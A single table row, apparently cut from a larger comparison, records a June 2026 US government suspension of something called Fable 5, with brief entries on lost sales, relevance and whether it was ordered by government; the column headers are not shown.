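| US suspension of Fable 5, June 2026 | Presumably lost sales | Not relevant, because the government decided | Unclear | Yes, by government order |
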